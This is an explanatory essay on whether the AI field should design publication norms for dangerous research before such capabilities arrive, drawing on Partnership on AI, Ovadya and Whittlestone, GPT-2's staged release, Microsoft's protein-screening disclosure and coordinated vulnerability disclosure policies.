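# Whether to write publication norms for dangerous AI research before the capabilities arrive

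## What publication norms are, and where the argument about timing began

A publication norm is a shared rule or habit about what research people make public, when, in how much detail and to whom. Every field has some, though they are often unwritten. Since 2019, researchers, lawyers and AI companies have argued over whether dangerous AI research needs new ones. A recurring question is whether a field should agree on how to handle a dangerous result before anyone has one.

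In a confidential project that began in late 2023, a team at Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could rework toxins such as ricin so that the screening software of DNA synthesis companies no longer caught them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team spent ten months developing tests and patches with outside partners, and kept the finding confidential until the patches were widely used. It then had to decide how much of its method to publish. The government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts it consulted disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint. Microsoft knew of no leading journal that had formally endorsed a compromise, so the team designed one, and *Science* accepted it for the paper of October 2025. A procedure agreed in advance might have saved the team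 months, but it might also have been the wrong one, written by people with some other danger in mind.

Work like this is called dual-use research because it has legitimate purposes but its results can also help someone cause harm. The risk from spreading the true information in it is called an information hazard.

"Publication" has to cover much more than journal articles. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, includes preprints, blog posts and open-source code in its definition. The term should also cover model weights, which are the trained parameters needed to run a model, and findings that AI models make themselves. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, counted 5,087 software flaws that those models had found and it had reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November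 2026. It knew of patches for 629, and somebody has to decide when to publish the details of the rest.

### Why AI research was open by default

Machine-learning researchers got their habit of openness from a dispute with publishers. In October 2001 forty people resigned from the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal*, and Jordan (2001), in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, circulated their reasons. They objected that institutions were paying $1,050 a year for unrestricted access and individuals $120, that authors received none of the money, and that the fees kept out a much larger community of possible readers. They urged everyone to move to a free journal that had started the year before. The dispute resumed in 2018, when the publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New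 Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?*, noted that about 3,000 people had pledged by 15 May not to submit to it, review for it or edit it.

The 2001 letter does not mention danger. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) named two motives behind the openness norm, neither of which concerns misuse. One was to spread the benefits of research across society, and the other was to let researchers criticise and build on one another's work. Aviv Ovadya worked at the Thoughtful Technology Project and Jess Whittlestone at a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence. The argument about timing comes largely from two papers they wrote that year.

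By then, researchers commonly shared trained models as well as papers, at least in language research. The digital-rights group EFF pointed to BERT, a language model that Google had fully open-sourced and that led to a lot of follow-up work within half a year.

Still, the default was never as open as people made it sound. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that few labs always published fully runnable systems, and that many left out the data, models or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical and commercial reasons. Labs have become less open since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the most capable systems as also the least transparent. According to figures from the index relayed by Fudan University, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without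 training code and made only 4 fully open-source. Labs have also restricted papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relayed accounts from current and former Google DeepMind scientists of stricter vetting before they could publish. Anyone who defends the old default against new norms is therefore defending a practice that the largest labs have already partly abandoned, each on its own terms.

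### Release options

Ovadya and Whittlestone split the decision about release into three choices, which combine to give many options between full publication and secrecy. People tend to argue about release as if it were a yes-or-no decision.

A lab first chooses what to release, which can be a complete working system or only the source code, the training data, the trained model, or a paper with more or less detail. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (October 2026) studies how material on public sites gets into the answers of AI search engines, which would also interest people who want to manipulate those answers. The team published its measurements, reasoning that a commercial trade in such manipulation already exists and that defenders need the numbers more than attackers do. It withheld its content-generation templates and any tooling that would make misuse easier.

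Partnership on AI distinguishes five approaches to timing publication. Delayed release means waiting until defences are in place, timed release means announcing a date and keeping to it, and evented release means waiting for a trigger, such as another group coming close to the same result. Periodic evaluation means setting a date to reconsider the question. Staged release means publishing weaker versions of a system first and stronger ones later, while watching for misuse in between. Computer security has the best-developed example of a timing rule, coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to publish 30 days after reporting a serious flaw and 45 days after reporting any other, or as soon as a patch is out. If attackers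 are already using the flaw, the target drops to 7 days. These limits apply to reports from 1 January 2027 and replace a 90-day deadline. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributed the change to the growing chance that someone else's AI will find the same flaw.

The remaining choice is who receives the work, which can be everyone, people who ask and pass a check, holders of a recognised safety clearance, or an informal circle of trusted groups. Microsoft chose the second option for its protein work. Choosing an audience is harder in AI than in software security, where a vendor is usually responsible for a flawed product. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight and so leaves researchers with no vendor to notify.

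### Five questions a norm must answer

Whittlestone and Ovadya listed five questions that a field has to settle when choosing among publication options. Microsoft happened to answer all five in the arrangement it made for its protein data.

| Question | Microsoft's answer |
|---|---|
| What release options exist? | Several tiers of data and code, from low-risk summaries up to critical software |
| When does each apply? | The tier depends on how hazardous the material is |
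| By what process? | Researchers state who they are and what they want the material for, and sign an agreement before they get it |
| Who decides? | A committee of biosecurity experts |
| Who runs it, and who pays? | IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, with an endowment from Microsoft |

The arrangement also has a procedure for declassifying material once the risk subsides, and for finding a new steward if IBBIS closes.

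The last two questions will probably take the longest to settle. A single team can draw up tiers in a few weeks, but a committee that outsiders trust needs members, money and some claim to legitimacy. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) listed who might weigh risks against benefits (the research team, its institution, an independent board, a government body or an international one) and thought that different harms might call for different judges. More recently, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposed four levels of disclosure so that a lab can show the evidence for a safety claim without exposing the capability behind it. The proposal answers the first question carefully but leaves open who would administer the levels.

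### The argument of 2019

Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to explain why people in the same field disagreed so widely about withholding research, rather than to say when anyone should do it. They traced much of the disagreement to three kinds of belief.

Beliefs about risks concern how bad misuse could get, weighed against the harms of secrecy, above all the concentration of power in a few wealthy labs and countries. Beliefs about efficacy concern whether withholding research achieves anything, since another group may well build and release the same thing, though a delay may leave time to prepare defences.

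The third kind, "beliefs about future needs", is the basis of the argument about timing. If AI systems with much greater potential for harm are likely soon, then it may be worth starting on norms and processes now, "regardless of whether they are needed for current systems". If such capabilities are unlikely for a long time, the same work "may be less valuable". Early work could still have some value in the second case, and neither case includes an estimate of how likely the dangerous systems are.

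The longer paper, which came out a little earlier, has a blunter version. For people who expect much more advanced systems in the relatively near future, and expect the potential for harm to grow with them, Ovadya and Whittlestone thought that starting now "probably makes sense". They then gave three separate grounds on which preparing looks unnecessary:

- much more advanced capabilities are unlikely to arrive;
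- they may arrive, but are unlikely to be dangerous;
- restricting release is unlikely to work in the future anyway.

Any one of these three conditions is enough to justify doubt, so the case for preparing requires all three to be false. The sentence in favour of preparing mentions only the first two. The third, about whether norms would work, appears only among the doubts, but it belongs on both sides, because somebody who expects catastrophic systems next year and thinks no rule could slow their spread has little reason to spend this year writing one.

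Keeping the grounds separate matters because different evidence bears on each. Fast progress in AI can undermine the first without affecting the third. The short paper discusses efficacy under its own heading, which makes this easier to see, but also leaves it with a conditional that sounds as if dates alone could settle the matter.

Neither paper defines "soon" precisely. The natural comparison is with build time, the time it takes to turn a proposal into a norm that people follow. A danger ten years away is close if the norm takes fifteen years to build and comfortably distant if it takes one. A field that waits for a clear sign of danger before it starts has only the warning time to build the norm, meaning the time between that sign and the capability's arrival.

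Whittlestone and Ovadya were neutral about what to withhold, but they recommended some preparation. They asked for regular workshops at the major AI conferences and for labs and journals to experiment with different release practices. The longer paper also recommends funding for institutions and for trial systems to vet people who request sensitive models.

### Designing a norm and applying one

Designing a norm means agreeing in advance on the answers to the five questions, while applying it means deciding what to release from a particular result. The 2019 conditional is only about designing norms, and much of the dispute since then has come from confusing the two.

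In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released a much smaller one. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", but predicted that the AI community would eventually have to deal with publication norms. A reader can accept that prediction and still think the decision was silly.

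Many critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold the model also dismissed the prediction behind it. Some called the withholding futile or a publicity stunt. Even if they were right that OpenAI misjudged one model, little would follow about how to handle a far stronger one. EFF objected that a unilateral decision endangered the open norms then in force. That is a fair complaint about a company acting alone, but it could equally be a reason to design shared rules. Conversely, the field's eventual need for rules does not show that this year's model should be withheld.

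A norm may also favour release. Partnership on AI expects that publishing as openly as possible will be the responsible choice in most cases. Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed out that organisations were already withholding results on their own initiative, so better procedures might make research more open.

Companies sometimes design disclosure rules before they apply them. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set out how the company would report flaws in other people's software. Its systems had already found some, but OpenAI said it was acting "in anticipation of future discoveries". It left the deadlines open because it expected its models to find more bugs and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, has set its deadlines well in advance. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for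 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reported a 60-day disclosure deadline from February 2027 and a 30-day one from January 2028.

Designing a publication norm takes staff time, meetings and some goodwill. Applying a restrictive one reduces reproducibility and can shut out researchers without the right connections. But the two activities aren't fully separate. Once a procedure for withholding research exists, a company can use it to protect a commercial advantage and cite safety as the reason, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. Somebody might reasonably oppose designing a norm because of how they expect it to be applied. That objection needs evidence about how institutions behave, which forecasts of AI capabilities can't provide.

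When nobody has designed a publication norm, research teams still have to decide what to release. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half the teams released their source code or prompts, and half withheld them. The papers released with code or prompts acknowledged the dual-use problem more often (19 of 27) than those released without (12 of 27). Only 8 of the 54 teams reported a flaw to someone who could fix it, limited access, or gave defenders advice specific to language models.

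## The case for preparing early

Some researchers were asking for publication norms before GPT-2 made the subject famous. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the field should sometimes delay or withhold a result for security reasons. The 26 authors included staff of both OpenAI and EFF, which found themselves on opposite sides a year later. They wanted the field to look into four options:

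- assessing risk before publication in sensitive areas, such as AI for hacking, and deciding on that basis how much to publish;
- central access, where customers use a capability through a provider's servers and never receive the code, as some companies already arranged for image recognition;
- sharing hazardous results only within a group of organisations that meet agreed criteria, such as good security and a willingness to let the others inspect them at random;
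- borrowing practices from other dual-use fields.

They were unsure whether risk assessment before publication would be "premature today", when few critical systems depended on AI and nobody knew very well which research mattered most for security. If it was premature, they asked what conditions would make it appropriate.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it currently published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The charter described the timeline to artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's name for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as uncertain, and it gave no date or trigger for the change in publishing. OpenAI quoted the clause about reduced publishing when it withheld GPT-2 the following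 year.

The case for designing norms now requires more than a prediction that they will become necessary. Advocates of early design offer several separate arguments for starting now, some of which hold even if dangerous AI is a long way off.

### Release is hard to reverse

A lab can release a withheld model later, but it can't take back one it has already released. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the access ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction. They also described three stages a capability passes through on its way to regular misuse. Their example is voice cloning, software that imitates a particular person's speech.

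People with bad intentions first have to notice the capability and believe that it will help them. A group that already edits voice clips for political manipulation will probably pay attention to a demonstration of voice cloning. A scammer may also have to persuade a superior to pay for it, which is easier once a respected outsider has vouched for the technique.

In the deployment stage, the scammer has to get the software working, and the difficulty depends heavily on what the researchers released. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that the less a team shares, the more skill and computing power an outsider needs to reproduce its result. A scammer who has only the paper may have to hire a machine-learning specialist, whereas anyone can use a finished product. Safeguards can also make this somewhat harder. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made its users speak particular phrases so that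 they could not simply feed in a recording of someone else. Conditions outside the lab matter too. Caller ID was easy to fake in the United States, so a scammer using a cloned voice could make the call appear to come from a relative's number.

The last stage is sustained use. Criminals will keep cloning voices only if it is profitable and they can tell that it is. Easy detection might deter them. But once a technique is simple to use and has proved profitable, it is much harder to stop than it would have been earlier.

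These stages help answer the common objection that nobody has misused a capability yet, since a lack of misuse may mean either that the capability is harmless or that nobody has made it easy to use. By 2019, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions on video in real time, had existed for three years, but nobody had turned it into an easy product and its creators had not shared their code. Researchers could also generate fairly realistic faces for well over a year before websites appeared that produced one for any visitor. After that, people setting up fake accounts no longer needed to steal photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could expose.

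Publication norms act mainly on the first two stages, where they can have opposing effects. Keeping quiet about voice-cloning scams may leave some criminals unaware of them, but it also removes the public pressure that might get telephone companies to stop callers faking their numbers. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought release practices could slow the ratchet and give society time to build defences, though they did not expect these practices to stop misuse altogether.

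Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI would err on the side of caution with its services when uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence came in. This order makes sense if constraints are harder to tighten later than to loosen.

The ratchet argument mainly supports care in releasing things. It supports writing norms early only if the first dangerous result may arrive before the field would otherwise have a norm.

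### Reviewers and trust take time to build

A team that found something alarming next week would struggle to get an outside opinion on whether to publish it. Partnership on AI reported in 2021 that peer review in AI was already overstretched and that researchers had more to gain from writing papers than from reviewing them. The team might also need a specialist from another field, whose employer may have no reason to pay for the time. Partnership on AI proposed a database of experts willing to help, which would be cheap to set up but of little use until people had joined it.

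If the team decides to share the work privately, it has to work out whom to trust. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, researchers in 2019 often did this by searching Google for the people who asked for their models, a method they considered error-prone. The trial vetting systems they recommended would take time to build. The closed group that Brundage and colleagues described would take longer, since competitors would have to agree on entry criteria and then let one another in to inspect.

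Journals can't easily set publication norms for dangerous AI research on their own. When they wrote ethical guidelines for stem-cell research, they followed an international society of stem-cell scientists. Partnership on AI noted that AI researchers had no comparable consensus about risk for publishers to follow. It also thought AI's rapid progress had given the field less time to develop such practices than biosecurity or cybersecurity had.

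*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a general version of this argument. It considers what would happen if AI replaced human research labour and produced a century of technological progress in less than ten years. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even AI far more intelligent than people would necessarily speed this up much. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. The agency was responding to an emergency and already had staff, money and legal powers, so a field that still had to create its agency would presumably need longer.

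Rules written in a hurry may also be bad. VentureBeat's *OpenAI explainability and reasoning should inform future AI models* reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman thought the worst case would be a release with effects so catastrophic that they forced a reactionary response. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, who believed that a decision made within twenty-four hours during the Cuban missile crisis would have been quite different and much riskier.

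The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on dual-use biological research, because of the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax attacks that followed. Partnership on AI encouraged AI researchers to consider a similar body and said it would be "preferable not to wait for an equivalent trigger event for AI".

That is hard to disagree with as a preference, but it is weaker as evidence, because the biology board shows that a field can build an institution after a shock, and there is no earlier board to compare it with. Partnership on AI itself thought the board's effectiveness was unclear, since the board had reversed its best-known recommendation, in the dispute over H5N1 influenza. Still, the remark does describe a bad habit. If a field's members find time to write a procedure only after a disaster, they will face the first disaster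 without one.

### Agreement is easier before anyone has the result

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. They imagine the United States and China racing to build superintelligent AI. Beforehand, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. The average payoff is the same, but ending up with nothing would be much worse. Once one country has won, it no longer has an incentive to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this period of uncertainty a veil of ignorance, a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls.

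The same reasoning applies to publication. Five labs might discuss a rule that any new method of automated hacking must go to defenders sixty days before it is made public. While none of them has such a method, each can expect the rule to sometimes delay its own work and sometimes protect its systems. Once one lab discovers a method, it knows that the rule will delay only its own work this time, and its rivals may become more supportive of the rule because it won't delay theirs. Outsiders would then have trouble telling whether either side was acting on principle or out of self-interest.

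AI labs can predict more about how the rule will affect them than competitors in the imagined race could, because the labs are not equally likely to get there first. A lab with a large lead can guess that the rule will bind it more often than it binds the others. But even that lab doesn't know which discoveries it will make, or whether someone else's will threaten its own products.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) also borrowed from Rawls, but suggested asking reviewers to imagine how people in different social positions would experience a new AI model. The exercise is useful, though pretending not to know one's own position is weaker than really not knowing it. The institute's scoring scheme fits the argument better. Each type of risk is weighted by how dangerous its consequences are. A reviewer scores each risk's likelihood in a given paper from 0 to 5, multiplies that score by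 the weight and adds up the results, so a risk with a weight of 10 and a likelihood of 3 contributes 30 points. If the average across reviewers exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand, the paper faces rejection, further review by outside experts or stricter conditions. The numbers would be crude, but if a conference settles the weights and the threshold before the papers come in, nobody can adjust them to block a particular competitor's paper.

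Individual researchers have their own reason to want the terms settled early, because someone who agrees to delay a paper may lose credit to another group that publishes the same result first. Brundage and colleagues imagined coordinating institutions that would hold back a paper until defences were ready while preserving its authors' claim to priority. This would work only if rival groups accepted that claim, and a group that has just been asked to give up credit for its own discovery is unlikely to agree.

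### Practice on low-stakes results

Reviewing research for danger is a skill, and most AI researchers have had little chance to learn it. Partnership on AI recommended that they discuss possible consequences in all their papers, even when no journal required it, to "exercise the muscle" of anticipating harm. It also argued for informal reviews inside labs and universities, which might miss risks at first but would reveal practical problems before anyone designed a more formal system. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested that publishers count the false positives in its scoring scheme and adjust as they went.

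OpenAI now defends its handling of GPT-2 in roughly this way. In 2026, Altman called the fear of releasing the model's weights "a misplaced worry," but said it led the company to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. He counted that practice among the most important things OpenAI had worked out.

A company's account of how its mistake turned out to be useful deserves some caution. The lesson was also mostly about products. Altman's principles have no equivalent of the charter's clause on publishing, so we can't tell from them whether the company got any better at deciding which papers to withhold. But the episode shows that an organisation can learn from a wrong decision about a fairly harmless model without doing much harm.

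In this kind of practice, a team that delays a harmless result and then releases it can find out that it was too cautious. It learns much less about the danger of releasing too soon, because a low-stakes result can't do much damage. Administrative problems, though, show up just as well with harmless material. A conference can find out how long a review takes, whether the experts answer their email, and whether approved recipients keep the files to themselves.

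### Procedures can make research more open

Labs make their own decisions to withhold work before the field agrees on when to do so. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, and its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists what other groups had done since the announcement. Hugging Face, which builds and shares AI software, had published a demonstration based on GPT-2 but decided against releasing the large model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model called GROVER and withheld its larger versions, at least at first.

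Ovadya and Whittlestone thought that procedures might lead to more openness, because without agreed rules a lab can keep a result secret without having to explain why. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property. They asked anyone who adopted new restrictions to give their reasons publicly. That would help outsiders, who often can't tell why a result is being withheld.

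Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that established processes and institutions could stop labs from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed one way to do this, a public list of rejected papers with the reason for each rejection, so that people could look for bias. A reliable system for vetting people who request a model might also help, since it would let a team share the model with some of them when it may well have refused everyone otherwise.

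The norms of openness that EFF defended included no way to stop OpenAI, or anyone else, from departing from them. An agreed procedure would at least give critics a standard to cite.

There is good evidence that labs withhold results on their own authority, but less evidence that a procedure would make them release more. The best example of one that did is probably Microsoft's protein work, where a system for vetting requests let the team publish a paper and still share the hazardous details with approved researchers. But Microsoft wanted to publish. A company that would rather keep its methods secret could ignore a voluntary procedure, or use it as the pretext Crootof warned about.

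Teams left to decide for themselves aren't reliably cautious either. Of the 31 teams in *Recognition Without Mitigation* that acknowledged their hacking agents could be misused, 24 reported no concrete step to prevent it. A procedure for deciding what to publish might therefore make some teams more open and others less so, which is roughly what we should hope for if current decisions are partly arbitrary.

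### How much depends on short timelines

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI's contribution catches up with the human one, research as a whole would speed up enormously. They think such an intelligence explosion is more likely than not to happen this century and "may well begin within a decade".

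Their case doesn't depend entirely on this forecast, however. They argue that many preparations would do little harm if they turned out to be unnecessary, and that by the time the evidence is conclusive it will be too late to start. They compare this to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. The comparison works best if the preparation imposes little burden and addresses the danger that actually arises. A publication norm might fail to meet either condition, and Partnership on AI has listed drawbacks that even well-meant norms can have.

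One form of preparation that takes little effort is the if-then commitment, a promise to take certain measures once tests reveal a specified capability. Until then, the only work is designing and running the tests. A publication norm could take this form without restricting any current papers. This would partly answer the question Brundage and colleagues raised in 2018 about what conditions would make restrictions appropriate.

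MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that some problems can wait. They see limited value in working on nanotechnology now, because it will probably come late in an intelligence explosion, when much better AI will be available to help. The case for leaving publication norms to a future AI is weaker. AI models are already finding thousands of software flaws, and dangerous findings are likely to turn up well before an AI that people would trust to write the rules.

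The arguments that release is irreversible and that institutions are slow give a reason to start now only if a dangerous result could arrive before the field has time to build a norm. That could happen if the capability is close, or if it is distant but will come with little warning.

It makes sense to agree on norms before anyone has a dangerous result, even if the danger is far off. The distance may help labs agree, since they know less about who will be ahead in twenty years than about who will be ahead next spring. Practice is also worthwhile in that case, provided that the danger eventually comes and people remember what they learned. The argument about openness would hold even if AI never improved again, because labs are already withholding research and a procedure that made them explain why would be useful now.

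## The case for waiting

Waiting here means not designing publication norms until the danger is clearer. Some of the best arguments for it come from people who wanted norms. When Partnership on AI published its recommendations in 2021, it also listed six ways they might backfire, and an organisation has little reason to invent drawbacks to its own proposals. Other arguments come from critics who disagree about how dangerous AI will become, and some of these critics don't discuss timing.

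### What a norm costs before anyone needs it

The most obvious objection to writing norms early is the time they take. AI researchers write papers against conference deadlines, so every hour they spend describing possible misuse is an hour taken from research, and reviewers have more to read. Partnership on AI accepted that the effort might outweigh the benefits. Suppose a large conference receives 10,000 papers a year and each needs a risk statement that takes two hours to write. The statements would take 20,000 hours a year, or about ten researchers working full time. If the dangerous capability is twenty years away, the field will have spent about 200 researcher-years on them before it needs the rule.

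This is the burden of applying a norm to every paper, though. Having a dozen people draft a procedure and set it aside until it is needed takes far less work, so the calculation is a strong argument against universal paperwork but only a weak one against designing something in advance.

Resentment could do more lasting damage. Many researchers have been frustrated by bureaucratic review boards, and Partnership on AI listed what might frustrate them again: reviews too slow for the pace of AI research, requirements without examples of how to meet them, unexplained decisions that look arbitrary or ideological, and rules that people can satisfy on paper while ignoring their purpose. It feared that bad policies would "increase skepticism of effective mechanisms". If that is right, a bad norm introduced before dangerous capabilities arrive could make it harder to introduce a good one once they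 do.

A review process can also create false confidence. Partnership on AI thought reviewers might make matters more dangerous if they believed they had covered every risk but had missed a serious one, especially if they reviewed each project only once.

Publication norms can also create bad incentives. Authors who expect a frank account of the risks to get their paper rejected will leave out the worst ones. A company might discuss minor problems at length to draw attention away from its core business. Partnership on AI's rule of thumb is that researchers who contribute more have a greater duty to consider the effects of their work, but it also noted that they could escape this duty by playing down what they had achieved. A careful list of possible misuses could give criminals ideas, so Partnership on AI suggested that authors show reviewers the full list and redact parts of it before publication.

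Its general answer was to try the recommendations, see what problems they cause and adjust them. The NeurIPS conference began requiring statements about broader impacts in 2020, so people can check some of these predictions against experience. Trying and adjusting seems mostly reasonable. Most of the drawbacks on the list come from bad design, and haste would add to them. But the risk of resentment limits how freely people can experiment, because a trial that annoys several thousand researchers does harm even if the organisers drop it after a year.

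### Rules written in ignorance

People who write a rule before a technology exists have to guess what it will look like, so a norm designed today is less likely to suit the capability when it arrives.

Partnership on AI suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, as laboratories do with microbes, and listed some features that might put a project in a higher level. These included techniques that make an activity vastly more scalable, advances in contentious domains, research that involves vulnerable communities or could infringe civil liberties, radical departures from common model designs, and research that lets machines impersonate people "or human capabilities".

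The list has aged unevenly. AI models that find thousands of software flaws plainly fall under the first item. The item about radical departures would not have covered GPT-2, which alarmed OpenAI despite its conventional design. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton described GPT-2 as the result of applying now-standard tools to a big new dataset. The item about impersonation would have covered GPT-2, but also a good part of other AI research, since much of the field works on imitating human capabilities. Partnership on AI called the list incomplete and meant it only to trigger extra scrutiny. Still, the list suggests that people who write rules without knowing what is coming make them too broad at least as often as they aim them at the wrong target.

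In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and similarly warned that regulation tends to freeze the categories it creates. A law that labels hiring or insurance "high-risk", for example, covers both software that decides who gets a job and software that only reads scanned forms. A law that divides decisions only into fully automated ones and all others would discourage companies from trying new forms of human oversight that fall in between. Drawing on earlier work by Marchant and Stevens, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that assessing risks in advance is poorly suited to AI because many of its risks are hard to identify before people use a system.

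Part of the difficulty is that harm depends on context. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because the criminal plan exists only in the attacker's own code. A reviewer judging a paper on persuasive writing is in much the same position.

A follow-up paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), adds two American precedents from the early internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts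 and the executive later rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

These cases show officials misjudging a technology, but they are weak evidence for waiting because neither mistake came from lawmakers starting too early. Feinstein's bill followed a bombing, and its first draft was the overbroad one. The encryption rules dealt with software that already existed. Both cases also concern laws, which are harder to revise than a conference's review policy.

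Advocates of early design can also reply that, of the five questions Whittlestone and Ovadya said a norm must answer, only the question of when each release option applies depends heavily on knowing the danger. A field can choose judges, find money and set up a way to vet recipients without knowing whether the first alarming result will concern toxins or software. Waiting for knowledge also carries the risk described by the Collingridge dilemma, that by the time people understand a technology well enough to control it, it may be too entrenched to change.

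### Empty alarms

GPT-2 is the standard example of a false alarm. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator?* reported that OpenAI had emailed details to selected journalists, who agreed not to publish before a set time. On 14 February 2019, many stories appeared about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web proposed a duller headline about OpenAI improving a machine-learning model for generating text.

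It is reasonable to fear that people who remember such an episode will discount the next warning, which may be correct. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because the GPT-2 affair is a single case and the people who mocked OpenAI may have distrusted it already.

The critics of 2019 did not all think dangerous AI was far away, although they are often described that way. Lipton agreed with OpenAI that realistic machine-written text posed some risk to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained neural networks to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He disagreed about what Whittlestone and Ovadya called efficacy. He thought withholding this model achieved nothing, since dozens of equally strong labs could be expected to produce similar work within a month or two.

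He also objected to the publicity. Another researcher, Anima Anandkumar, had accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Lipton thought there might be some truth on both sides, since OpenAI's staff might have been genuinely worried, but the company also had a record of using its blog to win attention for immature work. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and admitted that others could reproduce the model, Lipton replied that trying to address an objection was different from answering it convincingly. He wanted a serious public conversation about the risks and thought a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start one.

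Somebody could agree with all of this and still want publication norms soon, partly because norms can also cover publicity. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that labs coordinate how they explain decisions to restrict or delay research, to prevent public mistrust and confusion. Designing a norm also need not involve raising an alarm, since a committee can decide who would review a dangerous paper without claiming to have seen one.

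### A respectable excuse for secrecy

Crootof's pretext problem gets worse if researchers have been taught that secrecy is responsible. Partnership on AI also found it hard to tell real caution from protecting valuable property. It tentatively suggested requiring authors to disclose their funding and any changes their employer had made to a paper, but it didn't know how anyone would enforce disclosure of the changes.

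The larger fear is that power over AI will be concentrated. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought the near-term dangers of proprietary AI were "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open-source systems. He expected proprietary systems to mediate what everybody reads and watches. People who worry about catastrophic AI can share this fear. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI*, a piece for the Future of Life Institute, that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence and determine its values.

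Narayanan and Kapoor describe some ways that "nonproliferation", their term for any policy that limits how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, could make AI less safe by concentrating it. If such a policy leaves only a few models on the market, thousands of products will depend on each, and one flaw will expose them all, much as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only the staff of a few companies would have the deep access that some safety research requires. A society that had relied on keeping the technology scarce would also be badly prepared if a model leaked.

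Labs already withhold research without a publication norm, so they don't need one as an excuse. Institutions that required labs to give reasons for withholding research would make those excuses easier to check.

This objection is a weaker argument for waiting than it looks. Companies will be as tempted to use safety as an excuse for secrecy in 2040 as they were in 2019, so the objection applies to badly written restrictions whenever they are introduced. It favours waiting only because, if the danger is distant, the public would live with the secrecy for years before the restrictions offered any protection.

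### What openness is worth now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about superintelligent AI, thought AI research should probably be more open in the short run. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that publishing code or algorithms spreads their benefits, since any number of people can use them at little extra cost. Bostrom expected the effect to be small because so much was already public. From a near-term perspective, he judged "pretty much any form of increased openness" desirable, with exceptions such as the code for autonomous weapons.

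He was less sure about the slightly longer term. A lab that chooses to be more open probably speeds up progress. A general rule that pushes every lab towards openness might speed it up by letting researchers share ideas, or slow it down by removing the profits that pay for research.

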